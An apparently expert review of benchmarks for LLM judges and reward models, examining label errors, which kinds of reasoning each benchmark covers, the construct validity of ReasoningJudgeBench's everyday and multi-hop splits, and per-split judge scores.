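A flagged item needs review, but its label may still be correct. Strong models can give the same plausible wrong answer while weaker ones guess, which produces the same pattern as a wrong label. The method flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that two independent experts had to answer correctly. Land and Bikel treat these six as false alarms, although they did not have specialists recheck them.

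The accuracy figures are also uncertain because the reference labels come from a model, GPT-5.4, which may share biases with the strong models whose disagreement triggers the flags. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 left the ranking of suspicious items almost unchanged, which rules out a direct influence on the flags but not a shared bias. The researchers also reviewed by hand every item above a stricter threshold, except those in GPQA Diamond, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a label when neither answer was clearly better.

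The method can also miss errors. If strong models make the same mistake as the key, or have memorised it, their agreement makes a wrong label look right. The audit reports a possible sign of such contamination in one reward model. The method also cannot detect most correct answers with flawed reasoning, because a strong judge that recognises the right result will usually agree with the label.

Wrong labels matter most when judges are strong. If a share e of the labels is reversed at random, a judge that picks the truly better answer with probability a has a measured accuracy of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e on single verdicts. With 5% of labels reversed, a judge that is right 60% of the time scores 59%, while a perfect judge scores 95%. Errors at this rate can decide the order of top judges that differ by only a point or two.

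### Checks on ReasoningJudgeBench

Xu and colleagues don't describe using a second checker, as JudgeBench did, or reviewing the source datasets' answer keys. Land and Bikel did not audit this benchmark, and its error rate could be higher or lower than JudgeBench's because the two share few sources beyond some competition mathematics. For some of its causal questions, the key records what most people think, which raises a separate doubt about what "correct" means.

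A similar audit of ReasoningJudgeBench would need only a record of which pairs each judge got right, and Xu and colleagues have already tested 32 judges on it. When Land and Bikel cut their panel to 29 models, 90 of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled, compared with 98 for the full panel. But their smaller panel kept the full range of ability, whereas few of the 32 judges are strong by current standards. Adding verdicts from newer models would make the audit more reliable, and people could then review the flagged pairs.

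## Which kinds of reasoning earlier judge benchmarks covered

The reward model ArmoRM scored 97.3% on the "Reasoning" section of *RewardBench*, where every item is about mathematics or code. A reasoning score applies only to the kinds of reasoning in the benchmark, and those kinds need to be named carefully.

### Names for kinds of reasoning

Xu and colleagues use several of the names below to describe ReasoningJudgeBench but do not define them. These definitions follow ordinary usage.

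| Kind | What it involves | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | Drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true | Every bus on this route stops at the hospital, and this bus is on the route, so it will stop there. |
| Inductive | Inferring a general rule or a prediction from particular cases, at some risk of error | The bakery sold out by noon on the last five Saturdays, so it will probably sell out this Saturday. |
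| Causal | Working out what brought something about, or what a change would bring about | The lamp works again with a new bulb, so the old bulb was probably the fault. |
| Commonsense | Using everyday knowledge that people rarely bother to state | An ice cream left in a hot car will melt. |
| Multi-hop | Combining several facts, none of which is enough alone | Whether a concertgoer can catch the last train depends on when the concert ends, how far away the station is and when the train leaves. |
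| Mathematical | Working with numbers, shapes or other formal structures | Four friends split a restaurant bill and add a 10% tip. |
| Domain-specific | Applying specialist knowledge | A pharmacist sees that two prescriptions are dangerous together. |

The categories overlap because their names describe different aspects of reasoning. Deductive, inductive and causal reasoning are forms of inference, while mathematical and domain-specific reasoning are defined by their subject. "Commonsense" describes where the knowledge comes from, and "multi-hop" means that the reasoner has to combine several pieces of information. The question about the last train is multi-hop, but it also requires arithmetic and the commonsense assumption that people walk more slowly in a crowd.

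Researchers put the same source dataset under different headings. Xu and colleagues count ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, as multi-hop reasoning. *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) puts it under "science/commonsense" reasoning, along with GPQA's much harder science questions. Xu and colleagues also describe StrategyQA as a multi-hop benchmark but place it in their "everyday" split. Comparing benchmarks by split name would be misleading, so the comparison below uses the source datasets.

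### Mostly mathematics and code

*RewardBench* has 2,985 items. The reasoning part has 1,431 of them, 447 on mathematics and 984 on code. The code items are the same 164 problems in six programming languages, so the reasoning part has at most 611 different problems. The reasoning score gives mathematics and code equal weight, so each mathematics item counts about 2.2 times as much as a code item. The 1,554 items outside the reasoning part test chat and safety.

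RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, covers a similar range. *AdaJudge* (2026) lists RM-Bench's domains as chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question. RM-Bench has 1,327 questions, each with nine style comparisons, which don't add another kind of reasoning.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the recycled questions of the first version with new ones written by people. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first version. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), its 1,865 questions fall into six groups: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Only mathematics is named for a kind of reasoning. Most questions come with one good answer and three worse ones, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. This format may account for part of the drop in scores.

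The widest selection of answer-key datasets before ReasoningJudgeBench, apart from JudgeBench's, was in PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) presented in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They describe it as covering 12 domains. Seven of these are subsets of 16,038 votes by chatbot users, sorted by such things as whether the question was hard or mathematical. The other five test correctness, each with one source dataset:

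- MMLU-Pro for general knowledge
- MATH for mathematics
- GPQA for science
- MBPP-Plus for code
- IFEval for following instructions that a program can check

For the correctness part, Frick and colleagues had four fairly small models answer each question 32 times. They kept 2,555 sets of answers and drew five pairs from each, for a total of 12,775 pairs. The same question can appear more than once with answers from different models. Unlike Tan and colleagues, they generally discarded a question if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, partly to avoid lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning. They made exceptions for datasets with very few answer options, where guessing matters most.

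### What JudgeBench added

JudgeBench went further than these benchmarks, although it is the smallest. The knowledge pairs that Tan and colleagues took from MMLU-Pro span subjects such as physics, chemistry and law. The 98 reasoning pairs are puzzles from LiveBench, a collection that its developers update regularly so that models are less likely to have seen the questions in training. Some of the puzzles are zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house or owns which pet. These are exercises in deduction. The 56 mathematics pairs come from competition problems in LiveBench, and the 42 coding pairs come from programming contests. (An appendix gives 46 mathematics pairs, but only 56 brings the total to 350.)

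Knowledge questions and logic puzzles therefore make up 252 of the 350 pairs, or 72%. The 270 pairs with answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fall into the same four categories: 154 knowledge, 51 reasoning, 34 mathematics and 31 coding. Later work on JudgeBench has not widened this range. JudgeBench-Pro, by Lai and colleagues, has more pairs, but they come from the same questions.

The table compares the benchmarks by the content of their source datasets. "Yes" means that the benchmark has a part of that kind, and the total includes that part's items. The table counts ARC-Challenge as academic knowledge, although Xu and colleagues call it multi-hop.

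| Benchmark | Total | Mathematics | Code | Academic knowledge | Logic and arguments | Inductive, causal, commonsense | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | 447 | 984 | – | – | – | Chat, safety |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 questions | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Chat, safety |
| PPE, correctness part | 2,555 answer sets | about 510 | about 510 | about 1,020 | – | – | Instruction following |
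| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 questions | Yes | – | – | – | – | Factuality, focus, instruction following, safety, ties |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | 56 | 42 | 154 | 98 | – | – |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 1,483 pairs | 260 | – | 360 | 538 | 325 | – |

The totals count different things, so they show what each benchmark contains better than they show which is largest.

### How large the gap was

Xu and colleagues describe ReasoningJudgeBench as covering "diverse reasoning settings not covered by prior work". This is accurate for inductive, causal and commonsense reasoning. JudgeBench already covered more than mathematics and code, but neither it nor the other benchmarks in the table had a part for any of these three. The claim is weaker for multi-hop reasoning. JudgeBench had no part named for it, but solving its zebra puzzles requires combining many clues.

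The older benchmarks did include some questions that involve the missing kinds of reasoning. The JudgeBench question about how a virus most commonly kills a cell is about a cause, although a model can answer it by remembering a textbook. Many chat questions in RewardBench must also require some common sense. But developers could not get a separate score for these abilities, so the results would not have shown that a judge was good at algebra but poor at causal reasoning.

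The gap existed even though suitable questions were available. ARC-Challenge dates from 2018, ReClor from 2020, StrategyQA from 2021 and FOLIO from 2022, and all of them have the answer keys that the JudgeBench procedure needs. Mathematics and code probably came first because developers were already training and testing models on them. Filling the gap required a different selection of source datasets, but no new method.

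The gap also concerns benchmarks in which a judge chooses between two finished answers. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes a separate group of benchmarks that test whether a model can criticise an answer, and gives CriticBench as an example. Such a benchmark can test the evaluation of commonsense or logical reasoning without using pairs of answers. ReasoningJudgeBench's claim to be new is therefore safest if it is limited to benchmarks that use pairs.

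### What ReasoningJudgeBench contains

Xu and colleagues divided their 1,483 pairs into four splits. Five of the sources for these pairs are tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks for language models.

| Split | Source dataset | Pairs | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop (598) | ReClor | 289 | Short arguments from standardised tests |
| | BBEH Boolean Expressions | 161 | Statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" |
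| | FOLIO | 88 | Formal logic in plain English |
| | ARC-Challenge | 60 | School science |
| Mathematics (260) | OlympiadBench | 184 | Olympiad problems |
| | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 38 | Competition problems |
| | BBEH Multi-step Arithmetic | 38 | Long calculations |
| Domain (300) | SuperGPQA | 300 | Graduate-level knowledge |
| Everyday (325) | BBEH Hyperbaton | 114 | Word order |
| | BBEH Causal Understanding | 89 | Causes of events |
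| | BBEH Disambiguation QA | 68 | What a pronoun refers to |
| | StrategyQA | 54 | Everyday facts in several steps |

Much of the benchmark extends what JudgeBench already covered. The mathematics and domain splits, which have 560 pairs, correspond to JudgeBench's mathematics and knowledge parts. The Boolean expressions and FOLIO questions add 249 pairs on deduction, which JudgeBench's logic puzzles also test. Together, these 809 pairs make up 55% of the benchmark. They are useful because they add examples and draw on other sources, but they don't widen the range of reasoning much.

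The clearest additions are the 325 everyday pairs and the 289 from ReClor, which together make up 41% of the pairs. A typical ReClor question gives a short argument and asks which statement would weaken it or which assumption it depends on. Weighing how far evidence supports a conclusion is closer to induction than to deduction, so the multi-hop split probably includes some inductive reasoning, although Xu and colleagues call only the everyday split "inductive".

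The everyday split is described as covering inductive, causal and commonsense reasoning. Hyperbaton, where the model has to infer a word-order rule from examples, is probably the inductive part, and Disambiguation QA and StrategyQA are probably the commonsense part. On that reading, the split has 114 inductive, 89 causal and 122 commonsense pairs. A judge's score on the whole split does not show which of the three kinds of reasoning the judge handles badly.

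Xu and colleagues give every pair equal weight, so larger splits count for more in the overall score. The multi-hop split accounts for 40% of the total, the everyday split for 22%, the domain split for 20% and mathematics for 18%. A ten-point gain on the multi-hop pairs therefore raises the overall score by four points, while the same gain on the everyday pairs raises it by 2.2. ReClor alone counts for almost as much as the everyday split. For a developer who cares mainly about commonsense, the split scores or an equal average of the four splits would be more useful.

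The domain split covers many disciplines but has few pairs in each. Xu and colleagues started from a random sample of SuperGPQA, which covers 285 disciplines, so 300 pairs come to about one per discipline if the sample is evenly spread. That is enough for an overall score on specialist questions, but it reveals almost nothing about law or medicine in particular. JudgeBench is more even, with a fixed 11 pairs in each of its 14 disciplines, but that is also too few to compare judges' performance across disciplines.

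ReasoningJudgeBench, which Xu and colleagues built to supplement existing benchmarks, contains no coding problems. A developer who also wants to test judges on code needs to add JudgeBench or a similar benchmark.

### What later benchmarks added

Benchmarks from around the same time and later have mostly added new settings for judging, such as long documents or other languages. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presented ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of answers that are supposed to rely on a document supplied with the question. The pairs form eight splits of about 250, covering question answering and summarisation. A judge should first check whether refusing to answer was right, then which answer is more faithful to the document, then which is more complete, and finally which is more concise. Each split tests one of these steps.

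The judge must read carefully and use some deduction to decide whether each claim follows from the text. It must also recognise when the text does not contain the answer, which many judges do badly. Skywork-70B had a consistent accuracy of 82.4% when the document contained the answer and one response wrongly refused, but only 11.2% when refusing was correct. OpenAI's o1, the best model overall with 55.3%, also fell from 96.0% to 48.4%. A judge that always prefers a substantive answer to a refusal would produce the same pattern.

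The same study includes a rare check on whether judges reached correct verdicts for the right reason. GPT-4o read the explanations written by six judges and decided whether each had applied the intended criterion. When only verdicts that passed this check counted as correct, consistent accuracy was about 20 points lower on average. GPT-4o may have misread some explanations, but the drop suggests that a score on a split named "completeness" partly measures something other than how well a model judges completeness, and the same could be true of a split named "causal".

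JudgeBoard uses a different format, in which the judge sees one answer and says whether it is correct. Four of its six source datasets are mathematical, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad problems, and the other two are ARC-Challenge and GPQA. Bi and colleagues included no dataset devoted to everyday situations, although one part of the benchmark has "commonsense" in its name.

The single-answer format exposes a judge's tendency to agree with whatever it reads. This tendency is harder to see when a judge has to choose between two answers, because it cannot approve both. About half of the single answers in each test are wrong, so a judge that accepts everything scores about 50%. Mixtral-8x7B came close to accepting everything on algebra problems, where it recognised only 5.4% of the wrong answers and had an overall accuracy of 53.2%.

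*LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents LRBench, a benchmark of long documents in medicine, law and academic reviewing. It has more than 100,000 annotated items, far more than any other benchmark discussed here. The annotations record whether a response breaks any of six principles: logical correctness, factual consistency, fairness, groundedness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhao and colleagues report that leading judges struggle to find subtle reasoning errors in long texts. LRBench tests specialist reasoning well beyond exam questions, but its "logical correctness" principle does not distinguish a faulty deduction from a misidentified cause.

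*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the four, again uses human preferences. It contains 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Annotators compared the answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice in writing. Unlike the benchmarks in the coverage table, it can be used to check whether a judge does worse in Yoruba than in English.

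However, PRIMEAPE is of little use as a test of reasoning. Mikhailov and colleagues favored instructions that people could assess without specialist knowledge, so they largely excluded domain-specific reasoning. Annotators also rated the two answers equally truthful in 72.4% of cases, leaving only about 600 pairs in which they judged one answer more truthful.

### Which kinds remain thin

None of these four benchmarks has a separate part for inductive or causal reasoning. Only JudgeBoard uses the word "commonsense", for science questions. A medical case in LRBench may well require causal reasoning, since a diagnosis is a claim about what is causing the symptoms. But LRBench doesn't label causal reasoning, so nobody can separate a judge's skill at it from its medical knowledge or its ability to read a long record.

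For pairs with an answer key, that leaves mainly the everyday split of ReasoningJudgeBench, which is limited by its small number of pairs and sources. All 89 causal pairs come from one BBEH task, and all 114 Hyperbaton pairs come from another. If a judge does badly on either task, the cause could be the kind of reasoning or something particular to the task, such as its wording or answer options. JudgeBench's logic part and ReasoningJudgeBench's Boolean expressions and FOLIO questions at least allow a comparison across several sources of deductive problems. Inductive and causal reasoning each need a second source before a low score is good evidence that a judge is weak at that kind of reasoning.

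## Inductive, causal and commonsense questions as tests of a judge

A low score on ReasoningJudgeBench's everyday split is evidence of poor inductive, causal or commonsense reasoning only if the questions require those abilities. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure.

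A judge can check a line of algebra by working it out again, and a program by following it on a test input. Fixed rules determine the result, and the question and answers usually contain everything the judge needs. Each of the four everyday sources lacks some of these advantages.

Three of the four sources are tasks from *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (BBEH). Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) built BBEH by replacing each of 23 older tasks with a harder one and revising the new tasks until two of Google's Gemini models both scored below 70%. The fourth source is StrategyQA.

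### Hyperbaton: inferring a word order

English speakers say "big red wooden box", not "wooden red big box". Each Hyperbaton question invents a variant of English by shuffling the usual order of eight kinds of adjective: opinion, size, age, shape, color, origin, material and purpose. The solver sees 50 to 250 examples in the new order and has to pick all the correct phrases from ten new ones. A program generates the questions, so the answer key follows from the invented rule.

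In one question, the examples establish that adjectives go in the order size, color, purpose, shape, opinion, origin, and that material comes before age. They don't show how the two sequences fit together. The phrase "medium-size brown walking triangular ridiculous russian dog" is correct because it follows the first sequence and uses no adjective from the second. Another phrase ends in "silly turkish brand-new banana", which puts age after origin, an order the examples don't establish.

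The right answer is the dog phrase alone. OpenAI's o3-mini worked out both sequences but assumed that the second follows the first, so it picked six phrases. Kazemi and colleagues suspect it made this assumption because material follows origin in ordinary English.

A judge can choose between these two answers by checking just one phrase on which they disagree, such as the one about the banana. But it must first infer the relevant part of the rule from the examples, whereas the rules of algebra are known in advance.

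Going from "medium-size aqua wrench" to "size comes before color" is induction. The rest of the task is mostly deduction, in which the solver combines the partial orders and notices what does not follow from them. The task also removes the usual risk of induction. The solver knows there is a rule, and the rule has no exceptions, so one clear example settles the order of two kinds of adjective. So a judge could do well on this task and still be bad at deciding whether a small sample supports a general claim.

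Hyperbaton's main strength is that nobody can answer it from memory. Its answer key is also certain, and random guessing almost never succeeds. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models that do well on established reasoning benchmarks found tasks in invented languages hard. It suggests that many of those benchmarks don't establish that success requires the ability they name. With an invented rule, the model at least has to learn from the examples, so Hyperbaton is a reasonable test of one narrow form of induction.

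### Causal Understanding: what people would call a cause

BBEH's Causal Understanding task has 200 questions of two quite different types. The larger group, 142 questions, comes from stories in *MoCa*. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took these stories from cognitive science papers and asked 25 crowd workers for a yes or no answer to each one.

In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who is not allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. When asked whether Billy caused it to break, people tend to say yes, because they often single out the person who broke a rule as the cause. An answer of "no, because it took both children's weight" would be wrong by this standard, even though it describes the physics correctly.

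Kazemi and colleagues used the votes to label each story "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous", with "Ambiguous" for stories where the two sides were within 20 percentage points of each other. In the prompt, they ask for "the answer the majority of people would give". The answer key is therefore majority opinion, so a judge has no calculation to repeat and must predict how people voted. That depends on which details sway people, such as a broken rule or an unusual event, and how strongly.

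With only 25 voters, chance affects the labels. For a story about a motion detector, 15 people said yes and 10 said no, so the label was "Ambiguous", but one more yes would have changed it to "Yes". If 70% of all people would say yes to a story, a random sample of 25 still has about a 19% chance of producing the label "Ambiguous". If people are evenly divided, the sample has a 23% chance of producing a "Yes" or "No" label.

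Even specialists can find the expected answer hard to predict. In another story, two employees, Zoe and Alice, log in to a computer at the same time, which deletes some emails. Zoe is breaking company policy by logging in, but Alice is not. Kazemi and colleagues explain that people tend not to regard Alice as a cause, and they treat a model's "Yes" as a failure, but their table of examples lists "Yes" as the correct answer.

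Nie and colleagues report "agreement" with people on these stories rather than "accuracy", because they don't want to imply that more agreement is necessarily better. Xu and colleagues describe their source datasets as having "objectively correct outcomes", but that is true here only in the sense that the votes are on record.

There is still a good case for using such a key. A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, and physics alone does not explain why people call the spark the cause. Someone who asks a chatbot who caused an accident wants the word used in its ordinary sense. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that reasoning models tend to favour formal validity over what people accept in everyday reasoning. It tested logic, but a similar tendency could affect how a judge assigns causes. However, the name "causal reasoning" also suggests working out what a new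 drug or a tax cut would do, which is different from knowing how people assign causes.

The other 58 questions ask whether something was a necessary or a sufficient cause. In one, flowers die in hot weather unless someone waters them. The weather is hot, a neighbor does not water her flowers, and they die. Her inaction was a necessary cause, because watering would have saved them. It was not sufficient, because in this story unwatered flowers die only if it is hot.

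Three experts in causal reasoning reviewed these questions, clarified the wording and changed six of the answer keys. A judge can check an answer by changing one fact in the story and working out the consequences, which is much closer to checking algebra than to predicting poll results.

Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 71% of the questions about necessary and sufficient causes (guessing gives 50%) and 45% of the poll questions (guessing gives 33%). It got 44 of the 45 stories labelled "Ambiguous" wrong. Xu and colleagues don't say how many of their 89 causal pairs belong to each type, and keeping only mixed-outcome questions may have changed the proportions. A judge's score on these pairs therefore combines two abilities in unknown amounts.

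### Disambiguation QA: deciding whether a pronoun is ambiguous

Each of the 120 questions in Disambiguation QA asks what a pronoun refers to, and one possible answer is that it's ambiguous. The answer key is the agreed view of a few careful readers. Ten of the BBEH researchers wrote the questions, and another researcher checked each one. They settled disagreements by bringing in a third person or rewriting the question together, and changed 25 questions in all.

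Xu and colleagues print one of their pairs from this source. Two friends are travelling in Europe, and one suggests going to London to visit his uncle. The text continues: "He has not seen members of his family for a while." The answer labelled correct concludes that "he" could be either the friend or the uncle, so the sentence is ambiguous. The other answer reasons that "he" most likely means the friend who suggested the visit. (The paper's appendix marks both answers as correct, evidently by mistake.)

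The rejected answer is sensible, since missing one's family is a natural reason to suggest visiting an uncle. To agree with the answer key, a judge must decide that the less likely reading is still plausible enough to count, and no rule sets how plausible a reading must be. J4R-7B, the judge that Xu and colleagues trained, chose the correct answer and explained that the friend was a valid reading but not the only one.

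Pronouns can be a good test of common sense, because grammar often doesn't show what they refer to. In "the cup would not fit in the box because it was too small", a reader needs to know about cups and boxes to see that "it" is the box. In the pair about the uncle, though, common sense favors the answer labelled incorrect, so that pair tests caution in interpretation more than everyday knowledge.

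Such caution is worth testing, since an assistant that silently picks one reading of an instruction may act on the wrong one. The label would be more convincing if a survey of ordinary readers supported it. If nearly all of them took "he" to be the friend, the sentence would be ambiguous only in a technical sense.

### StrategyQA: common sense or recall?

StrategyQA consists of 2,780 yes/no questions that don't spell out the steps needed to answer them. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with the title of their paper, *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* To answer that question, the solver has to think of comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented, whereas "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" already includes that comparison.

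The researchers gave crowd workers a topic from Wikipedia and a required answer, yes or no, and had them write a question to match. Other workers broke the question into steps and looked for evidence in Wikipedia. In a sample of 100 questions, experts agreed with the answer key on 94 and disagreed on two. The other four were ambiguous or had no definite answer that the experts could find.

One question is whether it is normal to find parsley in several sections of a grocery store. The correct answer is yes, because fresh parsley must be kept cool and dried parsley can sit on a shelf. A wrong answer might be that parsley is a fresh herb and stores keep fresh herbs with the vegetables, so it will be in one place. Each step sounds reasonable, but the answer overlooks dried parsley. To find this error, a judge may have to supply a fact that neither the question nor the wrong answer mentions,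 whereas in algebra it can find the error by checking the written steps.

The parsley example needs only common sense, but many StrategyQA questions depend on facts that few people know. One asks whether Hillary Clinton's deputy chief of staff in 2009 was baptised. Another asks whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery, which requires knowing what the battery is made of and the melting point of that material. *Rethinking with Retrieval* also classes StrategyQA as commonsense reasoning, so Xu and colleagues are following existing practice. Bean and colleagues warn that commonsense tasks make it hard to separate a model's reasoning from what it already knows.

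Geva and colleagues' baseline model answered 63.6% of the questions correctly on its own and 70.7% when given the relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. Missing facts explained some of its errors, but most remained. The researchers themselves got 87% right with access to Wikipedia, and failed mainly when they could not find the evidence. Current models know far more than this 2021 model, so recall is probably a smaller obstacle now.

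The strongest argument for calling StrategyQA a commonsense test is that the solver must work out which facts are relevant, even when the facts are obscure. Testers could measure this skill separately from knowledge of the facts, because the dataset includes the steps for every question. Questions average 2.93 steps, so checking a judge's knowledge for the 54 StrategyQA pairs in ReasoningJudgeBench would take about 160 short questions. If a judge knows all the facts and still prefers the wrong answer, its reasoning is at fault.

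### The multi-hop sources

The sources of the multi-hop split raise similar doubts about whether its name fits. For instance, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) gives the original version of Boolean Expressions as an example of an "algorithmic" task.

In the BBEH version, the solver must find the one true expression among five. A program builds each expression from "and", "or", "not" and statements whose truth is known, so the key is certain. Suppose that two of the options are:

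- not (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or (24 − 2 is greater than 48 / 2)
- (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) and not (24 − 2 is greater than 48 / 2)

The capital is Ottawa, and 22 is not greater than 24, so the first expression is false and the second is true. An answer that gets the comparison wrong would choose the first. A judge can tell which answer is correct by evaluating either expression, much as it would trace a short program.

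Whether Boolean Expressions tests multi-hop reasoning depends on the definition. Geva and colleagues define a multi-step question as a series of steps, each a lookup or a logical operation on earlier results, and Boolean Expressions fits that definition. But in the usual multi-hop question, one fact leads to the next. To tell whether Tom Cruise was married to the female star of *Inland Empire*, the solver must first identify the star. In the expressions above, knowing the capital of Canada does not help with the arithmetic.

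Kazemi and colleagues added such statements because a model had been solving the plain version with a line of Python code. It is reasonable to include the task because it tests whether a model can carry out many dependent steps without a mistake, but "multi-step logic" would describe it better. GPT-4o solved only 22.5% of these questions, and guessing gives 20%, so many of the correct answers in these 161 pairs may be lucky guesses.

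ReClor's questions and answer keys come from standardised tests. In an invented question of the same style, a café's sales rise after it is repainted, and the owner concludes that the new colour attracted customers. The solver has to pick the fact that most weakens this conclusion. The right choice is that an office building opened next door in the same week, and a wrong one is that the paint was expensive. The question involves little multi-hop reasoning because the argument is short and complete, but a judge must consider a rival cause to see which fact bears on the conclusion. Some ReClor questions may therefore test causal reasoning more directly than the poll questions do.

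FOLIO questions ask whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. If every member of a choir can read music, and Tom can read music, it is uncertain whether Tom is in the choir. Concluding that he is reverses the rule. FOLIO also includes formal-logic versions of the questions, which let a program verify the answer keys. A judge can check each step against the premises, so the label "deductive" fits well, and "multi-hop" also fits when the conclusion depends on several premises.

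ARC-Challenge takes its science questions and answer keys from school tests written for people. Its developers kept questions that both a simple search method and a simple word-association method had answered incorrectly. A typical question might ask why a metal spoon in hot soup feels hotter than a wooden one. The right answer is that metal conducts heat better, and a judge that knows this one fact can immediately reject a wrong answer, such as that metal produces heat. Some ARC questions combine several facts, but the name "multi-hop" fits StrategyQA, which is in the everyday split, more consistently.

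### Can one task represent a kind of reasoning?

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out that psychologists usually test reasoning with a range of tasks, such as number sequences, syllogisms and analogies. It also describes a way to check such tests by seeing whether the scores correlate with other measures as the theory predicts. If Hyperbaton measures inductive reasoning, models that do well on it should also tend to do well on other inductive tasks.

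BBEH allows a rough check because it has a second task that Kazemi and colleagues describe as inductive. Linguini uses problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out how an unfamiliar language behaves from a few examples. These are the shares of questions that three models solved in early 2025:

| Task | Random guessing | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini, high effort |
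|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbaton | 0.0% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 32.0% |
| Linguini | 0.0% | 15.5% | 19.5% | 17.0% |
| Causal Understanding | 38.0% | 54.0% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| Disambiguation QA | 21.0% | 51.7% | 50.0% | 58.3% |

o3-mini scores 26 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 on Hyperbaton but 2.5 points lower on Linguini, a gap small enough to be chance with 200 questions. A developer who had seen only the Hyperbaton scores would have expected o3-mini to be much better at learning rules from examples in general. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, and these scores measure solving rather than judging, but they don't support treating Hyperbaton as a stand-in for inductive reasoning as a whole.

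A larger study, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), compared how a large sample of models ranked on each of 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, the predecessor of BBEH. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after adjusting for model size, since larger models tend to do better at most things. The highest correlation, 0.93, was between two tasks that both involve recalling the attributes of items in a list. The lowest, 0.11, was between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about who is lying.

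These results suggest that one task can represent another when both require nearly the same operations. They give much weaker support for using one task to represent a category as broad as induction or causal reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a broad ability separately. For the everyday split, that would mean publishing a score for each source under its own name, so that readers don't mistake a poor result on adjective order for a poor result on inductive reasoning as a whole.

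## Does skill at judging mathematics and code carry over to other reasoning?

The argument for adding other kinds of reasoning to a judge benchmark is that developers use judges on much more than mathematics and code, and that a judge that does well on those two may do worse on the rest. If both are true, a score based only on mathematics and code can mislead developers about how far to trust a judge or which one to choose.

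### What developers use judges for

According to *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), developers who train models by reinforcement learning began with mathematics and soon added subjects such as history and economics. They also need judges for agents, which browse the web and operate software with little supervision. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues built FARE, a family of judges trained on 2.5 million examples, for this wider range of work.

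In one experiment, the judge model FARE-20B supplied the reward for training another model on questions from several subjects, including chemistry. FARE-20B compared each answer with a reference answer, and the trained model's average score on six tests rose from 34.3% to 45.2%. When a simple text-matching program replaced the judge, the average reached only about 39.6%.

However, four of the six tests are mathematical. In a second experiment, judges picked the best of ten answers to questions that were all about mathematics or code. Developers plausibly need judges for other subjects, but most of this evidence that a judge improves a model's results comes from mathematics and code.

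### ReasoningJudgeBench scores by split

Xu and colleagues tested 32 judges on ReasoningJudgeBench. The table shows the consistent accuracy of 11 of them on each split. RM-R1-32B and RISE-Judge-32B are fine-tuned for judging, and the others are general-purpose models.

| Judge | Mathematics | Multi-hop | Domain | Everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 90.38% | 77.59% | 65.33% | 58.15% |
| o4-mini | 89.62% | 74.92% | 59.33% | 52.31% |
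| o3-mini | 91.92% | 65.72% | 57.33% | 49.85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.54% | 68.39% | 46.67% | 42.15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15% | 65.05% | 41.67% | 40.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.85% | 55.52% | 42.00% | 36.92% |
| GPT-4o | 54.23% | 51.34% | 39.33% | 32.31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.77% | 40.13% | 36.67% | 40.00% |
| RM-R1-32B | 69.23% | 52.51% | 28.00% | 33.85% |
| RISE-Judge-32B | 55.38% | 45.65% | 40.33% | 27.69% |
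| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.46% | 48.49% | 40.33% | 35.69% |

(The paper prints these scores twice. Its main table exchanges the multi-hop scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the figures here come from the appendix, where the split scores reproduce the published averages.)

All 32 judges did better on mathematics than on everyday questions. The gap ranged from about 3 points for Qwen2.5-32B to 46 for DeepSeek-R1. A high score on mathematics does not guarantee a high score on everyday questions, since o3-mini scored 92% on mathematics but 50% on everyday questions.

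DeepSeek's R1 and V3 come from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length before answering. R1 scores 27 points higher than V3 on mathematics, 10 points higher on multi-hop questions and 3 points higher on everyday ones, but no higher on the domain questions. If this difference in training caused the gains, it helped mainly with judging mathematics.

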